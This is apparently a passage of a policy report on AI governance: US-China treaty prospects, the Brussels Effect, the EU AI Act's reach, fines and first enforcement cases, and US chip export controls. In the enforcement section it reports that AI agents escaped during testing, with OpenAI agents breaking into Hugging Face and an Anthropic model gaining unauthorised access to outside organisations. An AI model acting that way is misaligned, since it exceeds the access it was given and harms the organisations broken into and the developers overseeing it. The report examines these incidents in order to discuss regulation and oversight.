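Under the US Constitution, a president can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. In 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a treaty banning all nuclear test explosions, although the United States had been the first to sign it.

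A president can make many international agreements without the Senate, but the next president can usually abandon them as easily, as happened with the Iran nuclear deal. MIRI's proposed limits would restrict what private companies may train and what researchers may publish, so a president could not put them into effect alone. Congress would almost certainly have to pass new laws, and opponents would challenge those laws in court.

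Ratification is much easier in China. Its legislature approved the World AI Cooperation Organization's founding treaty less than four months after it was signed in Shanghai. The difficulty is persuading the leadership to sign a treaty that restrains China. Brookings lists several issues the dialogue has to address, including American chip controls, Chinese access to American models and how to treat open-source models.

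Chips will be especially hard to settle. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that big disputes over them remain. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Nvidia's H200 is still the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence, and Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of them, so an offer of more H200s is unlikely to persuade China to show much restraint. China would probably ask for better chips or the machines to make them, which Washington fears would help China take the lead.

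The two countries may also prefer different kinds of limit. If both stopped training new models at the same time, American developers would keep their lead of some months. Under a fixed ceiling on capability, Chinese developers could keep improving until they reached it, and the lead would disappear. Raising the ceiling in steps, as in Plan A, would reduce the problem, but the two countries would argue over the limit again at every step.

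### Could a deal between two countries grow?

Countries have widened a small agreement before. In the summer of 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a partial ban on nuclear tests in less than two weeks, after years of failed talks. They then opened it to all countries, and more than 100 joined. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where states could detect them from a distance. It allowed underground tests, largely because the negotiators could not agree on inspections.

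France and China, which both had nuclear programmes, refused to join the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and later tested bombs in the atmosphere. Most of the states that did join had nothing to test. An agreement on frontier AI could spread similarly, quickly among countries without frontier developers and slowly among the few that might build their own. It would still achieve a great deal as long as the United States and China had nearly all the computing power.

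The incident channel would be the easiest part to extend to more countries because it does not restrict any country's developers. Ten governments would need 45 links to connect every pair directly, but only ten if each connected to a shared office. The countries and companies that signed the Paris Call have already promised to share alerts and could be among the first to use the channel. Choosing a location for the office would be difficult because Washington would be very unlikely to accept the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai as the host, and it might see a UN office as the start of the global governance it opposes.

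### Whether it takes a crisis

One view, associated with the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, is that only a crisis will end the deadlock. The history of nuclear diplomacy offers some support for this. The Washington-Moscow hotline and the partial test ban both came within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, and states adopted the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl.

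The claim is too strong for modest agreements, since Washington and Beijing agreed on their dialogue and incident channel without a disaster, though the summer's accidents may have helped. The claim is more plausible for a treaty that limits frontier AI. Neither government has shown any sign of accepting such a treaty.

A crisis could also make agreement harder. The Soviet Union could not blame Chernobyl on a foreign attack, but if an AI system shut down a city's electricity, there would be doubt about who had sent it. If the two governments suspected each other, both might speed up their work on military AI instead of negotiating. A severe enough accident might leave nobody able to negotiate. If a smaller one created the political will for a treaty, governments would probably use whatever draft and inspection methods were ready, so both are worth preparing beforehand.

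### What could happen by November 2027

The United States and China are very unlikely to have both ratified a treaty limiting the training or release of frontier models by Guterres's deadline of late November 2027. The Council of Europe's convention had one ratification about two and a half years after its adoption, and the World AI Cooperation Organization got its first signatures a year after China proposed it. Both require much less of their members than such a treaty would, and Washington has not agreed even to negotiate limits.

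A non-binding framework that most UN members support is much more likely than a binding treaty. Governments could agree on general baselines for testing and reporting when the Global Dialogue meets in May 2027. The United States might stay out, in which case the framework would have little influence over most frontier developers.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. They could make real progress there without a treaty by publishing a shared definition of an incident and naming the offices that will answer the messages.

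## How one jurisdiction's rules spread to others

The United States and China are unlikely to agree on limits for frontier AI soon, so for now binding rules come mostly from individual legislatures. *The Brussels Effect* (2012), by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, gives the best-known explanation of how such rules spread abroad. It draws on the European Union's influence in fields such as competition, privacy and the environment.

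Bradford describes two forms of the Brussels Effect. In the de facto form, a company follows an EU rule even in countries that do not require it, usually because making one product is cheaper than making two. In the de jure form, another country's legislature copies the rule. Both differ from extraterritorial reach, where the law itself applies to people or companies abroad. For example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to an American website that serves people in France. The de facto effect occurs if the website chooses to give its Brazilian users the same rights, and the de jure effect occurs if Brazil's legislature then passes a similar law.

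Other governments may resist a law that reaches too far beyond its own borders. The EU once required airlines to buy emission permits for entire flights into Europe, although by one calculation only 9% of the emissions from a San Francisco to London flight occurred in European airspace. After the United States, China and others objected, the EU limited the scheme to flights within Europe. Foreign governments have less reason to object when a company chooses to adopt a European rule.

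### Bradford's five conditions

In *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), Bradford argues that a jurisdiction can set rules for the world if it meets five conditions:

- It has a large market, so that companies lose more by leaving than by complying. An EU directive on scrapping cars affected Korean and Japanese carmakers, which sell many cars in Europe, but hardly affected American ones, which sold almost none there.
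- It has the capacity to write good rules and enforce them. European and American toy standards are similar, but a study cited by Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, found ten times as many recalls of Chinese toys in the EU.
- It prefers strict rules. A company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the others too, so a lenient regulator has no influence abroad.
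- It regulates inelastic targets, meaning people or things that cannot easily move away. European consumers stay where they are, whereas a tax on financial trades could drive the trading to another country.
- Companies find it impossible or too expensive to follow different rules in different markets. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

The first four conditions make companies obey the rule in Europe, and the fifth leads them to apply it elsewhere. Sometimes they have no legal choice. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell. American authorities had cleared the deal, but two companies cannot merge in one country while staying separate in another. More often companies apply the rule elsewhere to save money. Dow Chemical made all its production comply with EU chemical rules to avoid running separate processes. Film distributors, by contrast, could easily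 sell DVDs that played only in certain regions.

Bradford argues that when all five conditions hold, the stricter regulator prevails even if the great powers disagree. The argument assumes that any product satisfying the strictest regulator is legal everywhere. If China required a chatbot to withhold information that Europe required it to give, no single version could satisfy both.

### What a company would do

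Suppose an American company earns $20 million a year in the EU, ignoring its ordinary running costs. Following a new EU law there would cost it $3 million a year, and a separate European version of its product would cost another $4 million. If the company instead changed the product everywhere, it would lose $1 million of business in other countries.

With one version for the whole world, the company keeps 20 − 3 − 1 = $16 million. With two versions it keeps 20 − 3 − 4 = $13 million, and if it leaves Europe it gets nothing. It therefore applies the EU rule everywhere. Its choice changes with the costs, shown here in millions of dollars:

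| Cost of compliance | Business lost elsewhere | One version | Two versions | Leaving | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 16 | 13 | 0 | One version |
| 3 | 6 | 11 | 13 | 0 | Two versions |
| 17 | 6 | −3 | −1 | 0 | Leaving |
| 17 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | One version |

The size of the European market affects whether the company stays. If it stays, the rule spreads only if a second version would cost more than the business the company would lose elsewhere by applying the rule everywhere. That loss tends to grow with the company's sales outside Europe, while the cost of a second version is often fixed. If a second version costs $4 million a year and the company sells $100 million a year outside Europe, it will apply the rule everywhere as long as the lost business is less than 4% of those sales. If it sells $1 billion, the limit falls to 0.4%. A company that grows mainly outside Europe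 therefore has more and more reason to make a separate European version.

A company can also win customers by following the rule everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung note that buyers in Australia and New Zealand treat the EU's CE safety mark as a sign of quality. A company that sells a safer product in Europe than elsewhere also risks criticism.

The company could also stay in Europe and ignore the law. Complying would cost it $4 million of its $20 million European income. If it would lose all of that income when caught, complying is the better choice only if the chance of getting caught is above 20%. Weak enforcement can therefore stop even a strict rule from spreading. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. According to a 2021 report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, 98% of the major GDPR cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved.

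### The GDPR as a precedent

The GDPR took effect in May 2018, and a year later leading European politicians were calling for an equivalent for AI. Siegmann and Anderljung consider the GDPR's de facto effect strong. They cite a finding that 58% of popular websites offered American users the right both to have their data deleted and to take it elsewhere. Microsoft also required its suppliers to comply with the GDPR, which put pressure on Australian firms with no European customers of their own.

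Other evidence suggests that companies often reserved the stronger protection for Europeans. Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* followed the privacy policies of almost 700 webpages for two years from November 2017 and found that most American online services treated EU consumers better than American consumers. *The Impact of User Location on Cookie Notices* (2021) found that most websites showed the same notices to all visitors, but that .com sites, which many global companies use, treated visitors inside and outside the EU differently. In a later test on 525 globally popular sites, visitors from EU countries encountered 50.5% fewer connections to trackers, according to Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it*.

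These results suggest that companies extended the GDPR's protections furthest where doing so cost them least. Once a company has built a tool for downloading personal data, offering it worldwide costs little, and few customers object. Ending tracking worldwide would cost much more, because tracking earns advertising money.

Legislatures copied the GDPR more widely. By March 2025, 172 countries had data privacy laws, according to Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws*. The total alone proves little about European influence, since Sweden passed the first national law in 1973 and other countries had been following for decades. The texts of the laws provide stronger evidence. A 2012 study by Greenleaf checked 33 laws from outside Europe for ten features of the EU's 1995 data protection directive that earlier international agreements lacked. Nineteen of the laws had at least seven.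 Brazil, Thailand, China, Saudi Arabia and India have since passed their first comprehensive privacy laws, all strongly influenced by the GDPR, according to IAPP's *Identifying global privacy laws, relevant DPAs*.

Bradford expected companies to drive much of this copying. Once exporters have adapted to a European rule, they have reason to lobby their own governments to impose it on domestic rivals. But Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clear case of this happening with an EU rule. The rule was a scheme for environmental management, and the result was a voluntary international standard rather than a foreign law. The heads of Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft called for an American equivalent of the GDPR, but it is unclear how hard their companies lobbied for one.

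Governments had their own reasons to copy the law. According to CEPA, a policy institute, many shared Europe's privacy concerns, and many wanted to keep data flowing to and from Europe. The EU allows personal data to move freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate, and Japan received this approval after strengthening its law. Bradford (2021) adds in *The European Union in a globalised world* that EU laws are detailed and available in many languages, which makes them useful to governments with few specialist lawyers.

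A copied law may work differently from the original. *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows* reports that Greenleaf told MLex the GDPR was usually the most important influence on new privacy laws, but that countries varied greatly in what they took from it. China's privacy law gives people GDPR-like protection from companies, but Siegmann and Anderljung note that it does not restrain state surveillance. The United States used its bargaining power to obtain special arrangements for data transfers without matching European standards, though the EU's top court struck them down in 2015 and 2020.

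### Standards, supplies and state laws

Rules can also spread through technical standards, which companies use to show that they meet a law's general requirements. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, for example, required some AI systems to be accurate and secure but left much of the detail to European standards bodies. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022) points out that these bodies work closely with international ones. A European standard could therefore become an international one, which governments elsewhere might adopt without copying the Act. But foreign companies and governments can use the international bodies to influence what Europe requires.

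Two jurisdictions can agree on mutual recognition, under which each accepts the other's tests or approvals. Siegmann and Anderljung write that the stricter side has usually had the advantage in negotiating such agreements. The safety institutes' work on common testing methods could make these agreements easier to reach for frontier AI.

A state that controls a scarce input, such as advanced chips, can attach conditions to its sale. Unlike the Brussels Effect, these conditions can influence a developer with no customers in that state, but they rely more on coercion than on market incentives.

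China has exported standards by building infrastructure abroad, as Bradford notes. A country that buys its networks and data centres from one supplier may find it expensive to switch to equipment built to another standard. Open-weight models could have a similar influence. A government that builds public services on a Chinese model starts with the developer's choices about which requests to refuse and which dangers to test for. The government can change some of those choices with further training, but many governments lack the staff to do this well.

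In the United States, one state's law can affect the whole country. Scholars call this the California Effect, because companies have often followed California's strict consumer and environmental rules nationwide to avoid making a separate product for one state. California's car emission standards also influenced federal ones. Siegmann and Anderljung think state laws are the most plausible way for rules like the EU's to enter federal law.

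### Which AI rules a company can confine to Europe

Rules about training are the hardest to confine to one market, because a separate European model could require a second training run. Siegmann and Anderljung call an early split in development "early forking" and expect companies to avoid it. But a European version may be cheap if the developer can comply by giving a finished model a little extra training or filtering its answers. A requirement to train on European data would even encourage separate versions.

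Companies can confine only some of the effects of European pre-release testing to Europe. If a European test shows that a model can help with cyberattacks, the developer learns that every copy of the model can do so. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that fear of lawsuits in American courts might then push the company to fix the fault everywhere. But a European rule that forbids release until a model passes the test applies only in Europe, so the company can sell the model elsewhere in the meantime.

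Protection against theft is harder to limit to one jurisdiction. A developer gains little by guarding a model in a European data centre if thieves can steal the same model from one in Texas.

Public documentation spreads easily because anyone can read a report that a company has published for European users. A confidential report to a European regulator helps other governments only if the regulator is allowed to share it or the company chooses to.

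Companies can usually vary product features by region easily. Tesla reduced Autopilot's functions in Europe with a software update and left cars elsewhere unchanged. A website can also use visitors' internet addresses to choose who sees a notice that they are talking to an AI. Brookings expects most websites to show such notices everywhere because they cost almost nothing. Siegmann and Anderljung are less sure, because limiting the notices to Europe also costs almost nothing. The outcome probably depends on whether customers find the notices reassuring or annoying.

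Rules about use are also easy to confine to Europe. A ban on real-time facial recognition by European police does not stop a company from selling the system to police elsewhere. Companies often apply human oversight requirements only in Europe, because covering more users takes more staff.

The rules that matter most for catastrophic risk therefore tend to be the hardest to follow in one market alone. This helps them spread, but only if following them everywhere costs a company less than leaving the market. In the earlier example, a company that could not make a separate EU version would follow the EU rule everywhere only if this cost it less than $17 million elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of world spending on AI at between 5% and 20%. A training cap as low as the one in MIRI's draft treaty would probably cost a frontier developer far more than its European profits,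 so the developer would leave Europe.

Bradford's condition about inelastic targets matters here too. A developer can move its training out of Europe but not its European customers, so a rule is harder to escape if it applies to every model sold in Europe, wherever it was trained. However, a developer that gives its models away has no European sales to lose.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

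Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They analysed the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, which regulated AI mainly by its use and imposed most duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those in medical devices or hiring. The Commission estimated that these duties would add at most 6–10% to the cost of developing such systems, while a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17%.

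Their main predictions were:

| Type of AI or rule | Will companies apply it worldwide? |
|---|---|
| Medical devices and other products already under EU safety law | Likely, if the requirements are new |
| Systems for hiring and managing workers | Plausible |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some |
| Notices that users are dealing with AI | Likely for some, but perhaps weakly |
| Government uses, credit scoring and other local services | Unlikely |
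| Bans on particular uses | Mostly unlikely |

They also thought other legislatures were likely to copy parts of the Act, especially its requirements for high-risk systems, and considered this more likely in China than at the federal level in the United States. But the draft had no equivalent of the GDPR's approval for data transfers, so foreign governments would have less to gain by copying it.

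Brookings predicted a smaller effect. It expected international platforms such as LinkedIn to apply the rules widely, because their algorithms use data from users in many countries. But a firm that builds separate hiring systems for different employers could follow the rules in Europe alone.

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that the GDPR is a good guide to AI regulation. Privacy law had established principles to build on, whereas regulators are still unsure what dangers AI poses and which rules would reduce them. Crum therefore expects governments to experiment and learn from one another, and the EU to borrow ideas as well as export them. He also argues that the AI market may not become as concentrated as the rest of the internet economy. That argument is weaker for frontier AI, where the market is already concentrated.

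Siegmann and Anderljung's prediction for general-purpose models depended on whether the final Act would cover them, how large the market for high-risk uses became, and whether compliance would require changes early in training. The final Act does cover these models. Testing the prediction requires knowing what developers would have done without the Act. Several companies had already promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before the Act's rules for such models took effect, so a framework that also satisfies the EU is not by itself evidence of a Brussels Effect. A change that a developer made for the EU and then applied everywhere would be much better evidence.

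## What the EU AI Act requires and how far it reaches

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. The rules for developers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. These rules matter most for frontier AI, and most leading developers are outside Europe.

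### A foreign developer enters the European market

The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to *Article 2 Scope*, a copy of the provision published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A Toronto company that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations therefore has to comply if it sells access to customers in France, even if it has no office or servers in Europe. The duties for models do not apply to the company if it turns European customers away.

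The Act reaches further for AI systems, the products that companies build on models. It covers a foreign company with no European customers if somebody in the EU uses its system's output. A Canadian agency that uses AI to rank applicants for a job in Lyon would have to follow the rules for hiring systems once they take effect.

The Act can still apply to a model that a company keeps in-house. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that using a model internally can count as placing it on the market if the processes it is used for are essential to a product the company sells or affect people's rights in the EU.

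If a model's training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. With 20,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed, the Toronto company would cross the threshold on the fifteenth day of training and finish after about six weeks. But it knows from its plans that it will cross the threshold, so the two weeks can start before training does.

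The company may argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that is just as capable, and it can change the threshold.

Before selling in the EU, the company must appoint a representative there. The representative keeps the model's documentation for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model developers. A representative who has reason to think the company is breaking the Act must resign and tell the Office why.

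All developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested them, inform businesses that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the first two duties. For a model with systemic risk, the Toronto company must also:

- evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave
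- assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU, including risks from the model's development
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- adequately protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks

The company does not need a licence to release the model. It judges for itself whether the model is safe enough, and the Commission can challenge that judgement. The Act is therefore much less strict than the licensing system Trager and colleagues propose, and it sets no upper limit on training.

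### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act's duties are vague about what counts as adequate protection or a proper evaluation. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, fills in the detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk. It concentrates on four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

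A company that signs the safety chapter promises to write a framework stating which risks it would not accept, and to send the AI Office a report on each model at release. It also agrees to file a first report within five days of learning that its model caused a serious cybersecurity breach, or within two days if the model caused a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had signed the voluntary safety commitments in Seoul a year earlier but refused to sign the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the list.

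Meta refused to sign the Code but is still bound by the Act, so it has to show the Commission that it meets the same duties in another way. xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. Signing brings some legal advantage, since the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

### Fines, recalls and their limits

The Commission's powers over model developers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can demand documents, examine a model and order a developer to reduce a risk. In September, a Commission spokesman said it could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

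The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can face a fine only if it acted intentionally or negligently. It can also face a fine for withholding information or refusing access to its model. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Suppose the Toronto company has worldwide sales of €2 billion and earns €80 million in profit a year in Europe. The maximum fine is then €60 million. If ignoring the Act saved €10 million a year, the fine alone would deter the company only if it thought its chance of getting caught was at least one in six. If the Commission also kept its model off the European market for a year, the company would lose €140 million in total, and a chance of about 7% would be enough.

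Because the fine depends on worldwide turnover, it is largest relative to European revenue for companies that make a small share of their sales in Europe. If the EU accounts for 5% to 20% of a developer's sales, the range Siegmann and Anderljung give for its share of world AI spending, the maximum fine equals 15% to 60% of a year's European sales. For a company that makes less than 3% of its sales there, the maximum fine would exceed a year's European revenue, and the company might prefer to leave the EU market.

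The Commission's enforcement powers work best against companies that run their models on their own servers and earn money in Europe. The Commission could order a Chinese developer to stop offering an open-weight model, but it could not recall existing copies, and it would struggle to collect a fine if the developer had no European income or property.

### The first enforcement cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign developers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that the requests went to more than 30 recipients and that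 some of the questions were about copyright.

The most important requests concern AI agents that escaped last summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission has not named the companies, but has said that its requests cover security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

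Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents because they happened during testing. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Whether the Act applies may therefore depend largely on whether the models were already on sale in Europe. In September the Commission declined to say which versions were available there.

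If the exemption is as broad as these lawyers think, a developer could test a dangerous model for months without having to report an escape. The Act's wording gives the Commission some grounds to dispute that reading. Developers must assess risks that stem from a model's development, and the notification rule can apply before training begins. But both provisions could apply only to developers that later bring the model to market, so a court may have to decide.

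Even a clear duty to report depends on the developer complying. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news site Yicai. The AI Office has since opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could alert it when a company fails to report.

These cases could have effects far beyond Europe. A company tests a new model before selling it anywhere, so if the AI Office made OpenAI build a more secure test environment, people in every country would be safer. So far, the AI Office is only known to have asked questions.

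### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its main effect was to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. Some press accounts still give the old date of August 2026, among them Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. These are the dates that now apply:

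| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The same duties for models already on the market by then | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers over model developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for older ones |
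| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The postponement may in practice last beyond the deadline. A company that sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless it changes the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

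The amending regulation barely changed the duties for frontier models. It changed one paragraph in the chapter on general-purpose models, removing the Commission's power to approve a code of practice and give it general validity throughout the EU. It describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". Meta therefore no longer faces the risk that the Commission will give the Code general validity in this way.

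The AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which would include finished products such as a developer's own chatbot. It can inspect these companies' premises in the EU and impose daily penalties until they comply, but it cannot inspect premises elsewhere, such as a data centre in Texas.

### Companies that cite the Act

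The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined what 2,973 companies around the world disclose about their use of AI. Hajdari reports that 47% of the companies citing the Act are headquartered outside the EU, which the foundation considers evidence of a Brussels Effect.

That percentage represents few companies. Only 13% of the sample, or about 386 companies, have a formal AI governance framework. Of these, 53% (about 205) cite the Act, and 47% of the companies citing it are outside the EU. That leaves roughly 96 companies, or 3% of the sample. American companies are the largest national group among them, at 35%, or about 34 companies.

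The significance of the 47% figure depends on what share of the companies studied are based in the EU. If 80% of the sample were based outside the EU, for example, only about 4% of non-EU companies would cite the Act, compared with 18% of EU companies. The foundation calls the effect "not yet broad-based" and finds it concentrated where companies have the strongest market incentives.

Hajdari describes the non-EU companies that cite the Act as having no legal obligation to follow it, but an American software firm with customers in Germany may have to comply just as a German firm does. Information technology firms account for nearly 40% of these non-EU companies, and many of them probably sell in Europe. Citations by firms that do are evidence of the Act's extraterritorial reach rather than of a Brussels Effect.

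A company can also mention a law in its annual report without changing anything else. The non-EU companies that cite the Act do better than EU companies on matters such as board oversight, but they may be large firms that already had good procedures. Checks on what AI systems do are rarer. Only 12.4% of all the companies require a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those have not worked out how to do it. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, cites the same study as a sign of growing influence but warns that "influence is not the same as impact".

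### Whether developers have changed their products

Companies' products would give better evidence of the Act's reach. The new duty to mark AI-generated content is a promising test, since a company can add an invisible mark to every image more easily than it can check where each user lives. Yicai reports that more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed a separate EU code on such marks. OpenAI uses two marking systems and has extended them to audio. But it began labelling images in early 2024, more than two years before the duty applied, so the Act cannot be the only reason it marks content.

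Several companies have instead treated Europe separately. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after the United States, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised questions. Apple introduced its AI features on American iPhones in October 2024 but held them back in the EU until the following spring, citing competition law. Meta released Llama 4, an open-weight model, in April 2025 under a licence that gave people and companies based in the EU no right to use the model directly.

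None of these cases is clearly a response to the AI Act, but they show that AI developers can delay or withhold a release in Europe without changing anything for other customers. A delay of a few months may cost a company less than redesigning its product for the whole world. The Act could still have an effect if the company used the delay to fix a fault in the model itself.

The safety chapter of the Code is harder to confine to Europe. Several signatories already had safety frameworks, so the chapter may have held them to existing promises more than it led them to make new ones. Even that would be useful, because a company that weakened its safeguards below the Act's requirements would now risk a fine.

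### Few legislatures have copied it

Legislatures elsewhere have been slow to follow the EU. Anda Bologa of CEPA found that the Act was "inspiring few others". Peru came closest, with two AI laws that resemble the EU's and 17 further bills, though analysts doubt it can enforce them. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand preferred lighter rules. Switzerland rejected the EU's approach and plans to adapt its existing laws to the Council of Europe's convention. Norway is incorporating the Act into its own law, but it adopts many EU rules because it belongs to the EU's single market.

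South Korea's AI Basic Act, which its parliament passed in December 2024, is the best-known partial copy of the EU's law. Like the EU's law, it has special rules for AI with serious effects on people's lives, requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative and places safety duties on systems trained with very large amounts of compute. But it does not require outside audits before release, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about €21,000. The EU's maximum for a model developer is at least 700 times as high. A foreign company might well comply with the Korean law to protect its reputation, but the fine gives it little reason to do so.

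Brazil's Senate approved a bill in late 2024 that sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU does, and sent it to the lower house. By then, industry had persuaded legislators to weaken some of the bill's rules for high-risk systems. Chile's government proposed a similar bill in May 2024. Bologa also counts Canada among the countries drafting such a law, but the Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended. Vietnam passed a law in December 2025 that sets several levels of risk for AI systems.

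Scholars cited by Bologa give several reasons for the slow spread. Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin considers the Act confusing because it combines product safety checks, protection of fundamental rights and voluntary codes. Marco Almada and Anca Radu of the University of Luxembourg argue that the EU moved ahead of international talks on AI. Most governments agreed that privacy needed protection, but many expect AI to bring more benefits than risks. Companies must also pay for much of the compliance work before they can sell anything, which is unattractive to a country trying to build its own AI industry.

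The EU has since postponed its high-risk rules, which weakens the case for copying them. In its regulation, the EU explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that compliance had proved a heavier burden than expected. Legislators in Chile or South Korea have good reason to wait and see how the rules work. But it is too early to conclude that the Act will have little influence. European privacy law took decades to spread, and Bologa notes that a scandal could lead governments to look for a ready-made text.

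### The 2022 forecast so far

Four years after Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast, only some of their predictions are ready to test:

| Prediction in 2022 | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies will apply rules for some high-risk systems worldwide | Too early, since the rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Some developers of general-purpose models will do the same | Most leading American developers signed the Code, but it is unclear what they changed because of it |
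| Some companies will tell users everywhere that they are dealing with AI, though perhaps weakly | The duty is four months old, and some companies already labelled content |
| Other legislatures will copy parts of the Act | Partly right: South Korea, Peru and Vietnam have laws with similar elements, but few countries have copied the Act closely |

Their forecast for models has held up reasonably well. They foresaw that legislators might add duties for frontier developers, and those duties are now the part of the Act most likely to affect people outside Europe. They based their most confident predictions on the high-risk rules, which by their estimate cover only 5–15% of the EU's AI market.

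They also counted on the EU's skill at writing and enforcing rules, but its record is mixed. Yicai reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would serve as the contact point for their regulators. National authorities will have to enforce many of the high-risk rules. The AI Office, which enforces the rules for models, took three weeks to send its first requests.

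## American and Chinese rivals to European rule-making

The EU influences foreign developers mainly by setting conditions for selling in Europe. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but it controls the chips that developers in other countries want, and most leading developers work there. China's developers give away capable models for anyone to adapt. In October 2026, the Chinese government proposed limits on what its companies may transfer abroad.

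### American law on foreign chips

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022 under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the department cited the same act when it issued its latest rule without first consulting the public.

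The United States has also loosened some of the controls. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set conditions under which companies could sell certain chips to China. Under the text in the Federal Register, a seller may ship at most half as many units of a product to China and Macau as to customers in the United States. The buyer must also screen out unauthorised remote users.

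In May BIS clarified that exporters need a licence to supply any company with a Chinese parent, even one outside China, as the trade lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain. Chinese developers could still rent chips owned by others, but BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, restricts this too.

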